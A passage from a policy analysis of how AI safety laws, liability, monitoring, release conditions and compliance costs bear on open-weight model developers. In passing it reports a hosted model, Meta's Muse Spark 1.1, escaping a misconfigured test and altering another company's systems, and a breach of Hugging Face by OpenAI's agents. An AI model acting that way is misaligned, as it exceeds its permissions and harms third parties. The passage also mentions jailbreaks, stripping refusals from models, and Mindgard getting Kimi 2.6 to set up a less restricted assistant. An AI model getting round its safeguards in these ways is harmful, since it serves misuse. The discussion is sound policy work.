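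Some opponents objected to liability as well as to the shutdown requirement. A coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, said that developers might be "held liable for downstream uses over which they have no control". A developer can insure against liability or set money aside for it, but neither would let it meet a duty to switch off a stranger's copy. California's enacted law penalizes a developer for its own failures, such as breaking its framework, and not for what a stranger does with the weights.

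### Monitoring and incident reports

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that a developer would have to report any safety incident affecting its model or any derivative version of it. De Gregorio's 2025 paper makes the broader claim that duties to monitor a model are disproportionate when the developer can't see how people use it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face write that controlling what users do with open-source models would seriously harm rights such as privacy. On this view, a developer that found a way to monitor downloaded copies would be conducting surveillance.

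The privacy argument holds up against any rule that requires developers to inspect private use, but no current rule requires this. Incident deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to suspect one, and most of the monitoring methods in the EU code work without logs. The late text of SB 1047 limited the duty for altered versions to those the developer controlled.

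Open-source software projects already handle faults without knowing who their users are. Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, a free system for running websites, describes the process in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his own site. Anyone can report a vulnerability privately to Drupal's security team, which keeps it confidential while volunteers or staff prepare a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Drupal can't make them do so. An open-weight developer could run the same process, but a person misusing a model, unlike a site owner, wouldn't want the fix.

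Some evidence of misuse is also public. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the usual label for models modified to remove refusals. A developer can find the ones based on its own model, download them and test what they will do.

The claim is therefore wrong about whether developers can comply, though an open-weight developer does learn much less than a host does. When Mindgard got Kimi 2.6 to set up a second assistant with fewer restrictions, CBS noted that with open weights this kind of activity could go on without the company knowing. But learning less also reduces the developer's work, because a developer that hears of fewer incidents files fewer reports. A host with the same number of users would probably have more to investigate and report.

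This conclusion would change if the AI Office ruled that the remaining methods are not enough for a dangerous model. It is already different for any company that has promised in its own framework to monitor traffic on all its models.

### Whether a release condition is a ban

The AI Alliance thought SB 1047 was meant to "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". The early text exempted models without hazardous capabilities, but a model counted as hazardous even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had trained it further. The Alliance argued that hardly any model would qualify for the exemption, since further training could introduce almost any capability. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* described the exemption as a demand that developers guarantee against misuse.

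The argument depends on what the experts may teach the model. If they could teach it anything and the developer were responsible for the result, the rule would ban open release of any model able to learn. A developer could meet the standard with a weak or carefully filtered model if the experts could only bring out what the model already knew. OpenAI's gpt-oss stayed below the company's High threshold even after malicious fine-tuning. That is one model from one developer in 2025, but it refutes the claim that no model can pass.

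A year after the veto, Ben Brooks made a broader version of the complaint in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He argued that laws exempting small models create a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier, and that an open-weight developer above it faces uncertain liability and no clear path to compliance. He also described repeated proposals in Congress, none of which has passed, that would have licensed only low-risk frontier models for open release and made it a crime to upload or even download others.

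The closest thing to his cliff in the current rules is Commitment 4 of the EU code, under which signatories proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Its effect depends more on the dangers a model poses than on its size or general ability. A model of any size that writes well but knows no virology can pass. If a model can build working attacks on an operating system, as GPT-6 Cyber can, its developer has no safeguard that lasts once others hold the weights. The condition then comes close to banning release until someone finds one, though each signatory sets its own criteria and no regulator has to approve a release in advance. The current state laws contain no release condition, although SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 did.

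Several advocates of more open-weight models accept a condition of this kind. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting large American developers from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after it had passed an independent risk evaluation. According to the proposal, the "zone" between models too weak to compete and models too dangerous to publish may be narrow.

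Buytaert would let governments block a release only in rare cases. He argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controls the relevant choice. Model developers would be responsible for training, testing and release, sites such as Hugging Face for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what a system may do without approval, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where manufacturers are responsible for the car, drivers need a licence, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving someone visibly drunk. He thinks a government should block a release only with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of shifting access to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight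 model had crossed that threshold, though he expected one to.

His principle assigns most duties well. It would move those that depend on control to hosting companies and product builders, who can perform them. It helps less with a copy that one person runs privately, because the only party in control is the user who intends the harm. The only other person who could have prevented it was the developer, by not releasing the model. Applied consistently, the principle therefore supports a release condition for dangerous models, and Buytaert concedes that release could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. He differs from the EU code mainly in wanting the government to show that the risk is unacceptable, whereas the code requires signatories to show that it is acceptable.

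Amodei had gone further a few weeks before the letter. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* quotes his proposal that the release of frontier models be "blocked or reversed" if they fail technical tests, as with aircraft. A regulator could reverse the release of a hosted model, but it could only block an open-weight model before release. It would therefore have to be stricter with open-weight models at the start, or accept that it could not undo a mistaken approval.

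MacCarthy also wants a ban on models that fail a safety review. He rejects the objection that nobody could enforce it, arguing that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law reaches both. Copies of WizardLM-2 stayed available for years after Microsoft deleted its own, but no government had ordered anyone to remove them, so the case is weaker evidence against him than it first appears. A ban would probably keep a dangerous model away from most businesses and casual users. MacCarthy admits that without international cooperation it would do little about people and servers abroad, and users abroad may matter most.

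### Who pays for tests and paperwork

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047's certification rules would handicap "entrepreneurs and open source projects to the benefit of big tech", because large companies have lawyers on staff while start-ups must hire them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the requirements might be impossible to meet because open-source AI keeps changing. Lemley agreed that compliance is much harder for start-ups than for companies like Google, and thought a significant burden remained after the amendments.

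SB 1047's cost threshold partly answered the complaint about paperwork for start-ups. Marcus pointed out that much of the bill applied only to models that cost $100 million or more to train, which rules out most small firms. Andreessen Horowitz had already argued that several of its start-ups had raised more than that, and that anyone who modified a covered model would fall under the law. The second claim does not match the summary in the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, in which the original developer stayed responsible if another company spent less than $10 million on further training. That rule spared small companies, but it made developers that had published their weights responsible for changes they could not see or prevent. The complaint about downstream responsibility was therefore stronger than the one about paperwork.

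The claim is weaker under current laws. The heaviest state duties apply only to developers above both the computing and revenue thresholds. In California, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report and report incidents, but a model card can cover most of the transparency report, and incident reporting is required only after a disaster. In the EU, most open-weight models fall below the systemic-risk threshold, where the open-source exemption removes documentation duties that still apply to hosted competitors of the same size.

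The firm also predicted that fixed thresholds would soon apply to start-ups, because the computing used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. If the computing used to train the largest open-weight models had grown at that rate from Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it would have passed 10^26 operations about eight months later. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates for three recent open-weight models were all far below that level. Some newer models have no public estimate, so one of them may have crossed a threshold, but the thresholds have not come to cover large numbers of open-weight models.

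A small company could still face high compliance costs in the EU, because the systemic-risk class depends on the model and not on its developer's revenue. A start-up that published a model above the threshold would need the same risk assessments as Google, though it would be less able to afford them. It would also need them if it kept the model on its own servers, so the cost doesn't depend on control of the weights.

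Testing is the one cost that open release raises. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights has to find out what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards and trains it further, while a developer that hosts its model may be able to rely partly on filters. Publication also makes it cheaper to give outside evaluators access. Brooks, who thinks liability rules are tilted against open developers, calls duties to get a third-party evaluation before release, share the findings and document the decision "relatively straightforward". His judgement is more useful here than either side's letters, because an advocate of open models has little reason to understate their burden. Andreessen Horowitz gives no estimate of what compliance would cost.

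Some proposals would cost more. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the results. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. The tests don't require the developer to keep control of the weights, since the tester can use the developer's copy. But a company that earns nothing from a free model would have to pay for the tests out of other income.

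### Whether the rules favour companies that host

Brooks gives the best reason to think the law burdens open-weight developers more than closed ones. Closed developers have custody of their models, so they can more easily comply with export controls, licences and uncertain liability rules, while open developers "must operate in an inherently unfavorable legal environment". Andreessen Horowitz had argued that SB 1047 privileged closed models, but mostly because the bill set up an advisory committee that could issue guidelines for open-source models. Those guidelines might have influenced courts, as the firm says, but they were weak support for that claim. The bill's release condition was better support, because a developer hosting its own model could have relied on filters and bans to meet it.

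Brooks is right that export controls put open-weight developers at a disadvantage, but the example is less clear than Brooks supposes. Anthropic had full control of Fable 5, yet it could obey the June 2026 order only by shutting the model off for everyone. A developer that had published the weights could not have complied at all.

However, some long-term burdens fall only on hosts. Under the EU code and California's framework rules, a developer no longer has to guard the weights of a model version once it publishes them, while a host has to keep doing so. A host also has to monitor the systems it runs and investigate what it finds in its logs. A company that publishes and hosts the same model still has to monitor its systems but doesn't have to keep the weights secret.

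For a model with no dangerous abilities, the rules are somewhat lighter for a developer that publishes the weights, especially in the EU. If the model does have dangerous abilities, a developer that hosts it has an advantage, because it can satisfy the release condition with measures that a publisher doesn't have. The state laws don't create this advantage for hosts, because they set no acceptable level of risk.

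Critics also suspect the motives of the companies that ask for rules. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said greater scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies were calling for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models undercut them. Von Thun and Loke both think the companies' safety worries are at least partly sincere.

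The companies have a conflict of interest, but simple regulatory capture doesn't explain their behaviour. In 2024 the leading hosts opposed the bill that supposedly favoured them. In 2026 OpenAI warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, signed the letter defending them, and backed the weaker Massachusetts bill. Anthropic's position has been more consistent and more convenient for a company that publishes no weights, although Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from testing.

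Defenders of open weights have interests too. The State of AI, a news site, notes that NVIDIA sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if a few providers serve everyone. According to MacCarthy, a campaign led by NVIDIA and the newly formed Little Tech Association is part of why the government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, lobbying in 2026 helped produce a federal arrangement under which hosts submit to testing but publishers of open weights don't, the opposite of what the capture argument predicts.

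### The answer that the risk is different

Some writers accept that the burden is unequal and defend it. In their 2025 report, Özcan and colleagues argue that openness should increase only with demonstrated safety, because published weights have "no undo button". They see a danger from well-meaning users as well as attackers, because users who train a model further can accidentally weaken its safeguards, and standard tests often miss the change. They also reject the argument that the lack of catastrophes so far shows that open weights are safe, since the first clear evidence might come after a dangerous model was in circulation.

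They give an example of how uneven the results are without common standards. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its hosted model Opus 4 carried potentially high risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 in May, and by July R1, which had few restrictions on its use, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. As they acknowledge, general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. The point holds without that comparison, because no outsider could check either company's judgement.

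MacCarthy draws a different conclusion from the same facts and wants identical duties for open and closed models. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that got out of a misconfigured test and altered another company's systems. When he wrote in August 2026, Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and he saw no sense in testing it less strictly because of that. Some people say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can strip them. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by retraining the models through the developer's service or by copying the models. This reply is weaker than the rest of his case, because a developer can inspect and refuse a retraining request on its own service but can't do so when someone retrains a downloaded model.

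The same test can also treat the two kinds of model differently. If a regulator tests each model as users will receive it, a hosted model gets credit for its filters, while an open-weight model has to pass without refusals. If the regulator tests both without safeguards, hosts get no credit for protections that work. Amodei doesn't choose between these approaches. He says that open weights potentially carry more risk, and that tests should determine whether they do and whether developers can reduce it, perhaps with newer training methods that keep different abilities in separate parts of a model.

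Supporters of open weights dispute the size of the difference. The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good example. Safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's staff when they asked for help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, they finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on their own servers. Amodei answers that broad access could just as well help attackers more than defenders. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while the defence would take years.

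In a 2025 evaluation by the US government's AI testing centre, which the Manhattan Institute cites, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, against 8% for American reference models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so publishing the weights doesn't by itself make a model easy for outsiders to take over. These results matter to a business that runs a model honestly and wants to keep intruders out, but they are less useful for judging what someone who wants the model to misbehave can do with their own copy, since that person can remove the refusals instead of tricking the model.

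Brooks argued in 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that other safeguards, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, would still work. The first claim is now less convincing for cyberattacks, because hosted models such as GPT-6 Cyber help to develop working exploits and the best open-weight models are months behind them. The second claim still holds, but such safeguards protect better against a homemade virus than against malicious software, because only the virus requires materials.

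Control of the weights seems to reduce risk most while a model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can. Anthropic's classifiers probably limited the help that the influenza researcher received. Suspending Fable 5 probably protected few people, because other models could produce the same exploit. A heavier burden on publishing is therefore easier to defend for a model that would be the first of its kind to go public than for one that matches what people can already download. But as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, even the small risks added by matching models can accumulate.

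### Releases that developers held back

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety tests, though no rule required it, and published the model the next month. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, cites the delay as an example of a company acting on its own judgement, without any shared standard or outside oversight. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations, so the extra tests informed OpenAI's decision but did not keep models that capable off the market for long.

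Brooks reports that Meta also delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed, citing "novel safety concerns". He treats both companies' decisions as signs of a precautionary mood spreading from developers to legislators. The decisions are evidence that worry about risk affects open releases, but not that a legal duty does. Companies also have commercial reasons to delay a disappointing model or keep a valuable one closed, and they may prefer not to give those reasons.

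The nearest case of a rule stopping an open release is cited in Andreessen Horowitz's letter. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its multimodal (image and text) Llama model in the EU because of the bloc's regulations. The letter doesn't say which regulation Meta meant, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin to apply until a year later. Privacy or competition law may have mattered more. The case supports a claim that European regulation as a whole can keep an open model out of a market, but it is poor evidence about the effect of the safety duties.

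The rules have had little time to discourage open-weight releases. SB 1047 never took effect, and New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force. California's law covers only models above a threshold that few if any open-weight releases have reached, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for only a few months. The reported American restrictions on Chinese models were still under consideration when the July letter appeared. A chilling effect would also be hard to see, because a company that decides against publishing a model's weights has no reason to announce which clause led to the decision.
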